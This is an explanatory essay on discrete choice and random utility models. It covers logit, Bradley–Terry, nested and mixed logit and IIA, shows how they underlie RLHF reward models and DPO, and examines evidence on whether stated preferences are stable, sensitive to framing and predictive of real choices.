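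A designer can guard against this by mixing a few randomly chosen questions in with the adaptive ones and leaving their answers out of the fitting. If the model predicts those answers much worse than it fits the others, either the person's preferences have changed or the model has the wrong form. Repeating a few early questions near the end helps to tell which. If the person reverses their earlier answers, that suggests change or noise. If the answers stay the same and the model still can't predict them, that suggests the model is missing an attribute or the person is following a rule that a weighted sum can't express.

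## Estimating utilities from choices

So far we have assumed values for the traveller's weights. An analyst sees only which tickets were on offer and which ones the traveller bought, and must estimate the weights that best explain those choices. This requires an assumption about how choices depend on utilities, and transport economists and AI developers mostly make the same one.

### From utilities to probabilities

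In a random utility model, the utility of option *i* is the sum of two parts:

*U*ᵢ = *V*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ

The systematic part, *V*, is calculated from attributes the analyst can measure. With the invented weights on price, time and carbon, it is −4.8 for the flight and −5.6 for the train. The random term, *ε*, stands for everything else that affects the choice. The traveller chooses the option with the higher sum of the two.

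The random term can also stand for differences between people. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of dinner recipes, where each recipe has an appeal common to all diners and each diner adds a private liking for it. So a 69% share for one option can describe a single traveller who chooses it 69% of the time, or a hundred travellers who each always make the same choice, 69 of whom choose that option.

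The logit model also assumes that the random terms are independent and all follow the same Gumbel distribution. This distribution is shaped like a bell curve with a long right tail, and the probability that a Gumbel term falls below *t* is exp(−exp(−*t*)).

Suppose the flight's random term happens to equal *t*. The flight then wins if the train's term is below *t* + 0.8, which has probability exp(−exp(−*t* − 0.8)). The analyst doesn't know *t*, so the next step is to average this probability over all values of *t*, weighted by how likely each one is. The average is an integral, and the substitution *s* = exp(−*t*) reduces it to

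∫₀^∞ exp(−*s*(1 + exp(−0.8))) d*s* = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)) = 0.69

The same steps work for any number of options. Because the terms are independent, each rival contributes its own factor to the integral, and the result is the logit formula:

P(*i*) = exp(*V*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*V*ⱼ)

With two options, only the difference between the random terms matters. The difference between two independent Gumbel terms follows a logistic distribution, so the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry directly from the logistic distribution, with the spread fixed at one. If the random terms are normal instead, the result is Thurstone's model, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) calls the Thurstone–Mosteller model. With the same amount of noise, the traveller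 flies 67% of the time under Thurstone's model and 69% under the logit. The choice of distribution makes little difference for a single pair, and the logit formula is easier to compute.

To estimate the weights, the analyst asks how probable the observed choices would be under each candidate set of weights. This probability is the likelihood. For independent choices it is a product with one factor per trip, and its logarithm is a sum:

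log *L* = Σₙ log P(option chosen on trip *n*)

Maximum-likelihood estimation picks the weights that make this sum as large as possible. Suppose the traveller makes the trip ten times with the same two tickets on offer and flies seven times. The log-likelihood is −6.93 if the model assigns a 50% probability to flying and −7.65 if it assigns 90%. It peaks at −6.11 when the probability is 70%, which requires a utility gap of log(7/3), or 0.85, compared with the true gap of 0.8.

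The estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is about 0.69, so a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.5 to 2.2, which corresponds to flying on 38% to 90% of trips. Ten bookings at the same prices also cannot show how much of the gap is due to price, time or carbon. With several hundred choices among varied tickets, all three weights can be estimated by logistic regression, which any statistics package can run. When utility is a weighted sum, the log-likelihood has a single peak, so the software cannot get stuck on a lower one.

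### What the weights mean

Dividing the other weights by the weight on cost converts them into euros. The traveller loses 0.5 of utility per hour and 0.02 per euro, so saving an hour is worth 0.5 / 0.02 = 25 euros to her. Avoiding a kilogram of carbon dioxide is worth 0.004 / 0.02 = 0.20 euros, or 200 euros a tonne. A railway deciding whether to spend money on shortening the journey can use the first figure directly.

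The individual utilities mean much less than the gap between them. If we add 10 to both, the flight scores 5.2 and the train 4.4, but the gap is still 0.8 and every probability stays the same. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and her choices between the two tickets don't show whether she likes travelling at all. To find that out, an analyst must also observe occasions when she could have stayed at home.

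The scale is arbitrary too. Suppose we double the random terms, perhaps because she now books in a hurry. She picks the option with the higher *V* + 2*ε*, which is also the option with the higher *V*/2 + *ε*. A logit model fixes the size of the noise by convention, so the analyst estimates 0.01 per euro, 0.25 per hour and 0.002 per kilogram. The gap falls to 0.4, and the model predicts that she will fly 60% of the time. AI researchers often call the logit model "Boltzmann rationality" and its noise level "temperature". In those terms, *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) points out that choice data identify only the product of the inverse temperature and the scale of the rewards.

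Doubling the noise halves both weights, so an hour is still worth 25 euros. A traveller whose estimated weight on time is 0.25 may therefore care about time as much as one whose weight is 0.5, but book more carelessly or respond to more things that the analyst hasn't measured. Comparing what they would pay for an hour removes this problem, although 25 euros may be a larger sacrifice for one of them than for the other.

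All of this assumes that errors are random and favour neither option. If the booking site hides luggage fees until the last page, her bookings will make her look less sensitive to price than she is, and no amount of data of the same kind will correct that.

### A second, identical flight

Suppose another airline starts a flight with the same price, time and emissions. The traveller has no reason to take the train less often. The logit formula nevertheless gives the train

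exp(−5.6) / (exp(−5.6) + 2 × exp(−4.8)) = 0.18

where it had 0.31 before. With a hundred identical flights, the train's share would fall below half a percent.

The cause is the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In the logit formula, the odds between a flight and the train are always exp(0.8), or about 2.2 to 1, regardless of the other options. A second flight with the same odds must therefore take its share from both the first flight and the train. This result depends on the assumption that the random terms are independent. If the traveller takes the train because a friend lives along the line, her reason counts equally against both flights. But the logit model draws a separate random term for the new flight, which gives flying a second chance to be chosen. Gérard Debreu made this objection in 1960 with an example about recordings of a Debussy quartet and a Beethoven symphony.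 The better-known version, with a red bus and a blue bus, came later.

A nested logit model puts similar options into groups, called nests, and lets the random terms within a nest resemble one another. A parameter *λ* between 0 and 1 measures how distinct the options in a nest are. With the two flights in one nest, the train's share is 1 / (1 + 2^*λ* × exp(0.8)):

| *λ* | Meaning | Train's share |
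|---|---|---|
| 1 | The flights are as distinct as flight and train | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | They share some of the unseen reasons | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | They are nearly interchangeable | 0.30 |
| Close to 0 | They are duplicates | 0.31 |

The analyst has to choose the nests, though, and the right grouping isn't always obvious. A night train could belong with the day train, because it also avoids the airport, or with the flight, because it also saves a working day. To estimate *λ*, the analyst also needs data from menus of three or more options, preferably menus that vary. Bookings made when there was one flight and one train don't show how the traveller would treat a second flight.

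A mixed logit model lets the weights vary between people and averages the logit formula over them. Suppose that 70% of travellers favour the flight by 3 units of utility and 30% favour the train by 3. The train's share is 0.32, much as before. Adding the second flight lowers that share only to 0.29, because few people were close to switching. IIA still holds for each person but no longer for the population. McFadden and the economist Kenneth Train proved that a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes.

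That flexibility makes the model harder to estimate. The average usually has no simple formula, so a computer must approximate it with many random draws. The analyst must also choose the shape of the distribution, and a careless choice gives strange results. For example, if the weight on price has a normal distribution with mean 0.02 and standard deviation 0.01, about 2% of the simulated travellers prefer to pay more. Separating lasting differences in taste from one-off noise generally takes several choices from each person.

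Some models cannot be fully identified from comparisons between pairs, however many the analyst collects. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that pairwise choices cannot identify the correlations in a model whose normal random terms may be correlated in any pattern. In the simplest case, all options are equally good on average, so choices between any two split evenly whether they appeal to the same people or to opposite camps. Choices of the best of three options do identify the correlations, and the number of choices required grows roughly with the square of the number of options.

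How much this helps depends on the task. On artificial data with strong correlations and equal averages, the model trained on best-of-three choices predicted 79% of new choices correctly, while the logit did no better than chance. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues report a modest improvement over the logit on real data about jokes, films and sushi. In one sushi dataset, accuracy rose from 66% to 68%. The correlations mattered more for choosing a menu of two items, where the logit selected two kinds of tuna. The correlated model replaced one of them with sea urchin, which some people love and others avoid, and more people then found a favourite on the menu.

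### The forecast for San Francisco's trains

The best-known success of the plain logit model was a forecast of how many people would choose an option they did not yet have. In 1972, McFadden's team surveyed commuters in the San Francisco area before they could take the new Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) trains. The team estimated a logit model from how these commuters already travelled to work and used it to predict how many would take BART. The official forecast was 15%. McFadden's *Economic Choices* reports that his team predicted 6.3% and that the actual share was 6.2%.

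McFadden attributed some of this accuracy to luck, given the size of the standard errors. Other parts of the forecast were less accurate. The model predicted that 55.8% of commuters would drive alone and 14.9% would take the bus, but the actual shares were 59.9% and 12.2%. Errors in these directions would be expected if BART took more of its riders from buses than IIA allows, although other faults in the model could also have produced them.

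Commuting suited the method because people make the same trip every working day, know their options and live with the consequences, so their choices are good evidence of what they prefer. The researchers could also measure times and fares for each person, including for the options that person didn't use. BART was a new combination of familiar attributes, and commuters' earlier choices had already shown how they traded fares against minutes of riding, waiting and walking.

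The forecast failed where that last condition did not hold. Train, who worked on the project, recounts in his textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* that the model at first treated walking to a BART station as a separate option and predicted twelve times the actual number of walkers. The team traced the error mainly to the neighbourhoods around the stations, where walking was a different experience from walking to the bus. The model gave a weight to minutes of walking without accounting for the surroundings.

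### Reward models are choice models

AI developers use the same model and estimation steps in a harder setting, where the options are texts that nobody has seen before.

Let *x* be the prompt and *y*₁ and *y*₂ the two answers that a rater compares. The systematic utility of an answer is its reward, *r*(*x*, *y*). For the traveller, an analyst would compute this number from three measured attributes and three weights, whereas here a neural network computes it from the prompt and the answer. Xu and colleagues, for example, start from a language model, take the list of numbers that it computes for the whole text, and add a final layer that forms a weighted sum of them. That last layer is an ordinary logit utility, except that the network learns the attributes as well as the weights.

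The probability that the rater picks the first answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)))), the same formula that gave the traveller's 69%. Training adjusts the network to maximise the log-likelihood of the raters' choices. If the network gives the two answers rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, the predicted probability is 0.69. If the rater then picks the first answer, training widens the gap between the rewards in proportion to 0.31. If she picks the second, training narrows it in proportion to 0.69, a larger adjustment because that choice had a lower predicted probability.

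The zero point is even less fixed than in the traveller's case. Raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so the developer could add any number to all the rewards for one prompt without changing any prediction. A poem that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a medical answer that scores 2, and the highest-scoring answer to a prompt may still be bad. The ratios of the traveller's weights were meaningful, but here nobody can say what the learned attributes are, so dividing one weight by another doesn't show what a rater would give up for accuracy.

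In the usual procedure, developers then train the chatbot to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a coefficient *β* times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* notes that the scale of the rewards matters only relative to *β*. Careless raters therefore not only make the rewards less accurate but also keep the chatbot closer to the original model. If the noise in their choices doubles, the fitted rewards halve, and developers would have to halve *β* to offset the change.

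Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, uses the same choice model without fitting a separate reward model. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, set out the derivation. The chatbot that best balances reward against the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(*r*/*β*). Solving this for the reward gives

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *β* log(new probability / original probability) + a term that depends only on *x*

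The last term is hard to compute, but it is the same for both answers and cancels when we take the difference. Developers can therefore put the chatbot's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and maximise the likelihood of the raters' choices directly. This shortcut is possible because the zero point of the rewards is arbitrary, which also makes them hard to interpret. Suppose *β* is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of the other. The implied gap in reward is then 0.5 × log 4, or 0.69, which gives a two-thirds probability that a rater prefers the first answer.

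### When raters see more than two answers

Assuming IIA does little harm to either method when raters compare two answers at a time, because no third option can distort the odds. Xu and colleagues show that it can do more harm when raters choose from a longer list.

Suppose the traveller's menu has one train and three identical flights. She flies on 69% of trips and spreads her bookings evenly, so each flight gets 23% and the train gets 31%. An analyst who fits a plain logit to these bookings will estimate that the train is better than any of the flights by log(0.31/0.23), or 0.30. This gap is in the wrong direction, and an assistant that acted on it would always book the train.

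Xu and colleagues produced this reversal in a reward model. When asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, with instructions that led it to choose an informative answer about 70% of the time. The reward model predicted about 70% of choices on test pairs when each training query had one answer of each kind. With three informative answers and one short one per query, accuracy fell below 50%, and the reward model tended to score the short answers higher. The experiment used standard methods and real language models, but the published results cover only one prompt and no human raters.

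The problem gets worse as the original chatbot improves. A better chatbot writes more answers of the kind that most people like, and those answers split the majority's choices among them. In the paper's simulation, the chatbot writes the majority's preferred kind 80% of the time. The paper proves a formula which implies that, at that rate, with four answers per query and unlimited data, training produces a chatbot that writes only the minority's preferred kind whenever the majority is smaller than about 66%.

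Some less common training methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning aims to make a chatbot's answers as varied as people's tastes, and treats the log-probability of each answer as its reward. Imagine that 60% of people prefer an idea that the chatbot can phrase in 10 ways, and 40% prefer one that it can phrase in 100 ways. Inclusive learning makes each phrasing of the first idea 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the second, but the second has ten times as many phrasings, so the majority's idea appears only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues suggest that such methods would favour long answers, since there are more ways to word them.

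They also mention a simple remedy, which is to convert each choice from a longer list into several pairwise choices. Whether this works depends on what the raters report. Suppose raters in the Oppenheimer experiment report only their favourite, and we count it as beating each of the other three answers. A rater who likes short answers then supplies three wins for short over informative, but a rater who likes informative answers supplies only one win for informative over short. Since 30% of raters like short answers and 70% like informative ones, short answers win 56% of these comparisons, and the reversal remains. If raters rank all four answers, each supplies three such comparisons, and informative answers win 70% of them, which matches the share of raters who like them.

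Nested logit is the obvious alternative. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* proposes grouping answers with similar meanings into nests, and describes using this model for RLHF as an open research direction. Someone would have to decide which answers count as similar, and this is harder for paragraphs than for flights.

### Relaxing the logistic curve

Bradley–Terry also assumes a specific curve, called the link function, that turns a gap in reward into a probability. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) develops methods that leave this curve unspecified and assume only that a larger gap makes the better answer more likely to win. The data then cannot identify the scale of the rewards, because a different curve can offset any change of scale. Kallus shows that this doesn't matter for training a chatbot, because the developer can fix the scale afterwards by deciding how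 far the chatbot may move from the original model.

Kallus compared three such methods with DPO on artificial data, running the experiment 1,000 times with 1,000 comparisons each. The true link ranged from logistic to a curve that is almost flat for small gaps and then rises steeply. A gap of 0.8 gave the better option a 96% chance of winning at the logistic end of this range, but only 53% at the other. All the methods did well when the link was logistic, but DPO got worse as the link moved away from that shape. The new method that re-estimates the curve during training performed best throughout. A test with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on 5,000 prompts showed a similar pattern, but it was repeated only four times, and Kallus advises reading it qualitatively. The method that had done best on the artificial data was also noisier in this test.

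Kallus built the departure from the logistic curve into the data in both tests, so the tests don't show how far real raters depart from it. The new methods also use the same curve for all comparisons, so they would still undervalue a medical correction that raters notice less reliably than a typo.

Tang and Feng changed both the feedback and the choice model. Their raters pick the best answer or the best two from a list, and training can use any choice model whose likelihood is practical to compute. One version extends the logit to rankings. Another, Mallows-RMJ, uses the order of the answers but not the size of the gaps between them. Each step down the ranking multiplies the chance of being picked by the same factor. Tang and Feng fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had GPT-4.1-mini judge its answers against those of older GPT-4 models on two standard benchmarks.

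| Training method | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| SimPO, a variant of DPO, pairs | 38.8% | 44.2% | 33.5% |
| Logit, best two | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Mallows-RMJ, pairs | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Mallows-RMJ, best two | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

Mallows-RMJ raised the AlpacaEval win rate by more than eight points with pairs alone, so much of the improvement came from the choice model rather than the richer feedback. Adjusting for length removes most of the advantage over DPO, which suggests that the judge partly rewarded longer answers. On another base model, Gemma-2-9B-it, DPO scored higher after this adjustment, 58.0% against 55.6%.

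Mallows-RMJ doesn't solve the problem of the second flight either. Suppose we set its factor so that the traveller takes the train 31% of the time when there is one flight. Adding a second flight ranked just above or below the first then cuts the train's share to 12%, which is worse than the logit's 18%.

A reward model made all the "raters'" choices in this experiment, and another language model judged the results. The win rates therefore measure how well each method learns from one model's scores to produce responses that another model rates higher. The experiment didn't test how well any of these choice models predicts what people choose.

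## Testing whether the answers are stable and predict behaviour

Software will fit a choice model to almost any set of answers. If the traveller filled in her 18 survey questions half asleep, it would still return weights for price, time and carbon, with a standard error for each. A standard error describes how much a weight would vary if she answered more questions in the same state and format. It doesn't show whether she would answer the same way next month or with her own money, so analysts use four tests to check this.

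| Test | What a pass shows | What a failure can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ask her the same question again later | Something lasting produces the answer, though it may be a habit or a misreading | The options are nearly equal for her, she has changed her mind, she wasn't paying attention, or she had no view |
| Change the wording or the response format | The answer doesn't depend on that feature of the question | At least one version of the question adds something of its own |
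| Change something that ought to matter, such as the amount of carbon | She takes that attribute into account | She is expressing a general attitude and ignoring the quantity |
| Compare her answer with a real choice | The answers can support forecasts in similar settings | She overstated what she would do, or circumstances differed when she chose |

### Asking again

People with stable values can still change their answers when a choice is close. In the logit model, the traveller flies on 69% of trips, so if we ask her twice, with the same weights and independent random terms, her two answers match only 57% of the time. The test is more informative when it shows which questions produce the changes and whether there are more changes than close calls can explain.

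*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the most detailed evidence on stability, from the repeated kidney-allocation questions mentioned earlier. The larger of its two studies covered 52 people. On three of the six repeated pairs, nearly everyone chose the same patient, and people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the other three, which were hard, they departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. Someone who departs 14% of the time would give the same answer on two occasions about 76% of the time. Only five of the 52 people answered all six pairs the same way every time.

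Carelessness doesn't seem to explain much of this. On the hard pairs, people took longer to give answers that differed from their usual choice. For one pair, these took 13.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 for the usual choice. People were asked to confirm each choice in a pop-up window, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They switched more on pairs where a model of their other answers scored the two patients about equally, as a random utility model would predict.

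It is less clear how much their weights actually changed between sessions. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Logistic models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 83% of pairs. Simulated respondents who followed a fixed rule without error reached only 89%, so imprecise estimation accounts for much of the disagreement. Models of two different people agreed on 78% of pairs, only slightly less than models of the same person, but this understates the difference because the models of different people used data from all their sessions and so contained less estimation error.

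In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with more people and eight patient features. Of the 1,410 participants, they analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, these people changed their response to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Models fitted to different sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. The researchers then split the participants at the median twice, by how stable their answers were and by how stable the models fitted to those answers were. The 147 above the median on both measures came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. The 153 below it on both kept using many features but considerably changed how much relative weight they gave each one. A Bradley–Terry model of this group's choices had an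 error rate 16 percentage points higher than one of the stable group's choices. For most of the sessions used to train it, the model for the less stable group also became less accurate as time passed.

Relying on fewer features could mean that people had worked out what they cared about or that they were tired. A developer would want an AI system to follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but the sequence of choices looks the same in both. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choice data alone cannot show which explanation is right and that researchers also need to collect people's reasons.

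Raters of AI outputs seldom see the same pair twice, so there is little data on how stable their preferences are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair was written with access to facts about the participant. Ten participants came back three days later and preferred the same answer again in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% where they had first called an answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. In some of the other comparisons, they may have switched to "about the same", which the scale allowed.

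This limits how accurately a reward model can predict a rater's choices. If we ignore ties and treat all the pairs as equally hard, a rater who repeats herself 68% of the time picks her usual answer 80% of the time. Even a perfect model of her preferences would then predict only 80% of her choices. Ten people are too few for an exact figure. Still, a developer who doesn't know the repeat rate cannot tell whether a reward model with 75% accuracy is poor or close to the limit.

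Developers more often report how much raters agree with one another, which is easier to measure but less informative about any individual. The figures vary widely. Raters in *TaP* (2025) agreed on nearly 80% of pairs of AI answers, while nine raters in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) gave scores with an average correlation of 0.97. Selecting raters for agreement can raise these figures. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), when OpenAI recruited raters for InstructGPT, an early chatbot trained with RLHF, it tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. But low agreement doesn't show that individual raters are inconsistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar two AI answers were. Each person gave much the same judgement when a pair was shown again in reverse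 order, but different people agreed only weakly about similarity of meaning.

### Changing the wording or the format

Random error should push answers in no particular direction. The classic evidence that a question's format can push them one way comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They gave 173 students pairs of gambles such as these:

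| | Chance of winning | Win | Lose otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe gamble | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

For each pair of a safe gamble and a long shot, the students first chose which they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the gambles one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. A person with one underlying ranking should put the higher price on the gamble she chose. The students picked the safe gamble about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they then put a higher price on the long shot. When they had picked the long shot, they priced the safe gamble higher only 6% of the time. In total, 127 students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe gamble.

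Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the pattern by how people work out each answer. To name a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually too little. They have no such starting point when they choose between two gambles. The prices fit this explanation, as students asked on average for $3.56 more than the long shots were worth and seven cents less than the safe gambles were. When another group named the most they would pay to play, the overpricing disappeared and reversals fell to 51%, with 27% in the opposite direction.

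Economists suspected that the students hadn't tried. In a third experiment, 14 students played the gambles for money on a roulette wheel after the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. They still reversed in 56% of the cases where they chose the safe gamble. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, tried to discredit the psychologists' finding as applied to economics but reproduced it. In their first experiment, people who chose the safe gamble reversed 56% of the time without real stakes and 70% of the time with them. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

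Collins and James (2015) note, however, that Cox and Grether reduced the incidence of reversals in 1996 by having people price the gambles repeatedly in a market that showed them the results. The casino patrons had plenty of gambling experience, but few can have had practice at naming a selling price for a bet.

Ratings and comparisons may not measure the same thing, which is a risk for AI developers. Someone who scores chatbot answers one at a time may start from whatever stands out, perhaps length or confidence, and give it less weight when she sees two answers side by side. Two developers could then hire the same raters but train their systems towards different behaviour because one collected ratings and the other collected comparisons.

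Rewording a request can also change how people rate it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases and by 15 points or less in 71%. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a paraphrase, which looks more like a misreading than a response to tone. These figures come from only three pairs of requests, and other wordings could easily give different rates.

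### Changing something that matters

A person's answers can also stay the same when they should change. If the traveller would pay 25 euros to avoid 125 kilograms of carbon dioxide and still only 25 euros to avoid 1,250, she is expressing support for the climate, and we can't work out a usable price per kilogram from her answers.

Economists met this problem when they used surveys to put a value on nature. In a study by William Desvousges and colleagues in the early 1990s, people said they would pay an average of 80 dollars to keep 2,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds, 78 dollars for 20,000 birds and 88 dollars for 200,000. The survey also described all three numbers as a small percentage of the bird population, which may have encouraged people to treat them alike. Richard Carson reviewed many such surveys and found that most of those that tested for sensitivity to scope, meaning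 whether people would pay more to protect more, detected some. This is a weak standard, because a survey in which people would pay 10% more for a hundred times as many birds can show a statistically significant effect and still be useless for deciding how many ponds to cover.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed that people can price products sensibly relative to each other even when the amounts they state depend on an arbitrary number. Business students were shown six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. They wrote down the last two digits of their social security number, decided whether they would buy each product for that many dollars, and then stated the most they would pay, knowing that the purchase might be real. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of 56 dollars for a cordless keyboard, compared with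 16 dollars for those in the bottom fifth. Yet almost everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one.

An analyst who varied only the wine's quality would have found orderly preferences and missed that an irrelevant number had set the overall price level. The traveller might likewise be sure that 200 kilograms of carbon are twice as bad as 100, while the first figure in the questionnaire determines whether she thinks avoiding a kilogram is worth 5 cents or 50. Her answers would then rank journeys by emissions correctly but would not reliably show when lower emissions justify a more expensive ticket.

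The harm ratings in PluriHarms are more reliable for ordering requests. For four pairs of requests, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one plainly more harmful than the other, and the milder request scored more than 15 points higher for harm in only 8% of ratings. This supports using the ratings to rank requests, but it doesn't show that a score of 60 means the same level of harm for every request. A developer who sets a threshold score for refusing requests has to assume that it does.

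### Comparing answers with real choices

People usually say they would pay more than they actually do, a gap economists call hypothetical bias. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy et al., 2005) pooled 28 studies and found a median ratio of stated to actual payments of 1.35, with a few studies reporting ratios many times higher. If that ratio applied to the traveller and her survey answers implied 0.20 euros per kilogram of carbon, her real choices would imply about 0.15.

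Discrete choice experiments have a similar weakness when they forecast whether people will take something up at all. Quaife and colleagues (2018), in *How Well Do Discrete Choice Experiments Predict Health Choices?*, pooled the few studies that had followed the same people from survey to real decision. The experiments correctly predicted the choices of 88% of those who accepted a treatment or service, but only 34% of those who declined. At those rates, if half of patients accepted a service, the experiment would forecast that 77% would. The forecast of which ticket the traveller buys may be less affected, because an inflated willingness to pay makes both tickets more appealing, and the effect partly cancels when she compares them.

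A mismatch between the survey and her behaviour doesn't by itself show that the survey was wrong, since the traveller may have booked her flight only because the railway's website crashed, or on an impulse she regrets. This test cannot determine which of the two answers to trust.

Many moral judgements can't be compared with a real choice. The participants in the kidney studies will never allocate a kidney, so nobody can check their answers against what they would do with two real patients. Researchers can test those judgements only in the other three ways.

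### What a stable answer can hide

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the public while they chose between kidney patients. Half of them used some feature in a way that a weighted sum does not capture, for example by counting it only beyond a threshold. Some considered fewer features to make the decision manageable. Six expressed doubt about their decisions, and some of those six said that more information about the patients might change their choice. Four changed an opinion during the interview. A pairwise answer records only which patient was chosen, so a confident choice and a reluctant one both appear as "Patient A". Collecting more of these answers would not have revealed that 17 of the 20 wanted substantial human oversight of an AI system that made such decisions.

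People can also give stable answers to a question the researcher didn't mean to ask. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both would pass a repeat test, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values, when a clearer instruction might have removed it. To find such cases, researchers have to ask raters what they thought the question meant.

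### Noise or construction

The traveller's answers could be unstable for two reasons. She may have a definite ranking that each answer measures with some error. Or she may often have no complete ranking and put one together from whatever the question brings to mind, a view Paul Slovic set out in *The Construction of Preference* (1995).

If a person already has a ranking and her errors are unbiased, averaging enough of her answers will recover it. If she constructs the ranking as she answers, a thousand answers to one questionnaire will give a precise estimate only of the ranking that questionnaire produces, and another questionnaire may give an equally precise but different estimate.

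There is evidence for each reading. The kidney judgements wavered most on close calls, as the noise reading predicts. Preference reversals and the social security numbers count against simple noise, because the experimenters could choose the direction of the errors. A true preference may still exist, with question formats adding their own biases, but recovering it would require knowing which format is free of bias, and the answers don't show that. The readings may also differ less than they seem to. Ghafouri and colleagues, who lean towards construction, accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that is reasonable to learn from.

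They separate this from a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no view. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot conversations, one person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a rater had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart, and classed 25 as non-attitudes. Because they picked the cases for being inconsistent, the figure doesn't show how common non-attitudes are. A bored rater could also produce the same scores.

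Discarding inconsistent raters is the obvious remedy, but it can also change the overall judgments of harm. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored requests 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the highly inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of this link may arise because someone who scores nearly everything at 95 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, a developer who filters raters for consistency will probably end up with a stricter AI system without anyone having decided to make it stricter.

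### Which questions about AI conduct people can answer

Many economists would object that these experiments use unfamiliar tasks. People rarely price gambles or birds, but they buy groceries every week and notice when they have chosen badly. The forecast of San Francisco's train ridership was based on choices of this kind, and preference reversals became less common once people had practice and saw the results. The objection seems right, but it supports trusting answers only about matters that are familiar, come up repeatedly with visible results, and have consequences for the person answering. Questions about how an AI system should behave vary widely in how well they meet these three conditions.

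| Question | Familiar? | Repeated, with visible results? | Consequences for the person answering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How detailed should answers to my work questions be? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Should my assistant check with me before it spends money? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which of two answers to a stranger's medical question is better? | Partly | Rarely | No |
| Should an assistant report a user whom it suspects of fraud? | No | No | Seldom |
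| Which patient should an AI system put first for a kidney? | No | No | Almost never |

Familiarity with a subject does not guarantee stable answers. The people who compared answers to their own ChatGPT questions knew the subject well, but they still switched sides or moved to a tie in about a third of repeats. They were choosing between texts in a survey, and their choices had no consequences. People can also give stable answers about unfamiliar subjects. Almost nobody had thought about kidney allocation before, yet people were at least 99% consistent when one patient had a clear advantage. Developers can therefore reasonably trust raters' judgements when one option is clearly better, even if the subject is unfamiliar. Those judgements are more doubtful when the subject is unfamiliar and the options are closely matched, as when raters decide how much privacy an assistant should give up to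 prevent a possible crime.

Developers can move some questions up the table by letting people try the assistant before they answer. Someone who has used an assistant for a month with a 50-euro spending limit, and has seen what it bought and how often it interrupted her, can say much more about the right limit than she could on the first day. People can't try out rare emergencies this way, but a developer can at least ask about them in two wordings on two different days and treat the difference between the answers as part of the result.

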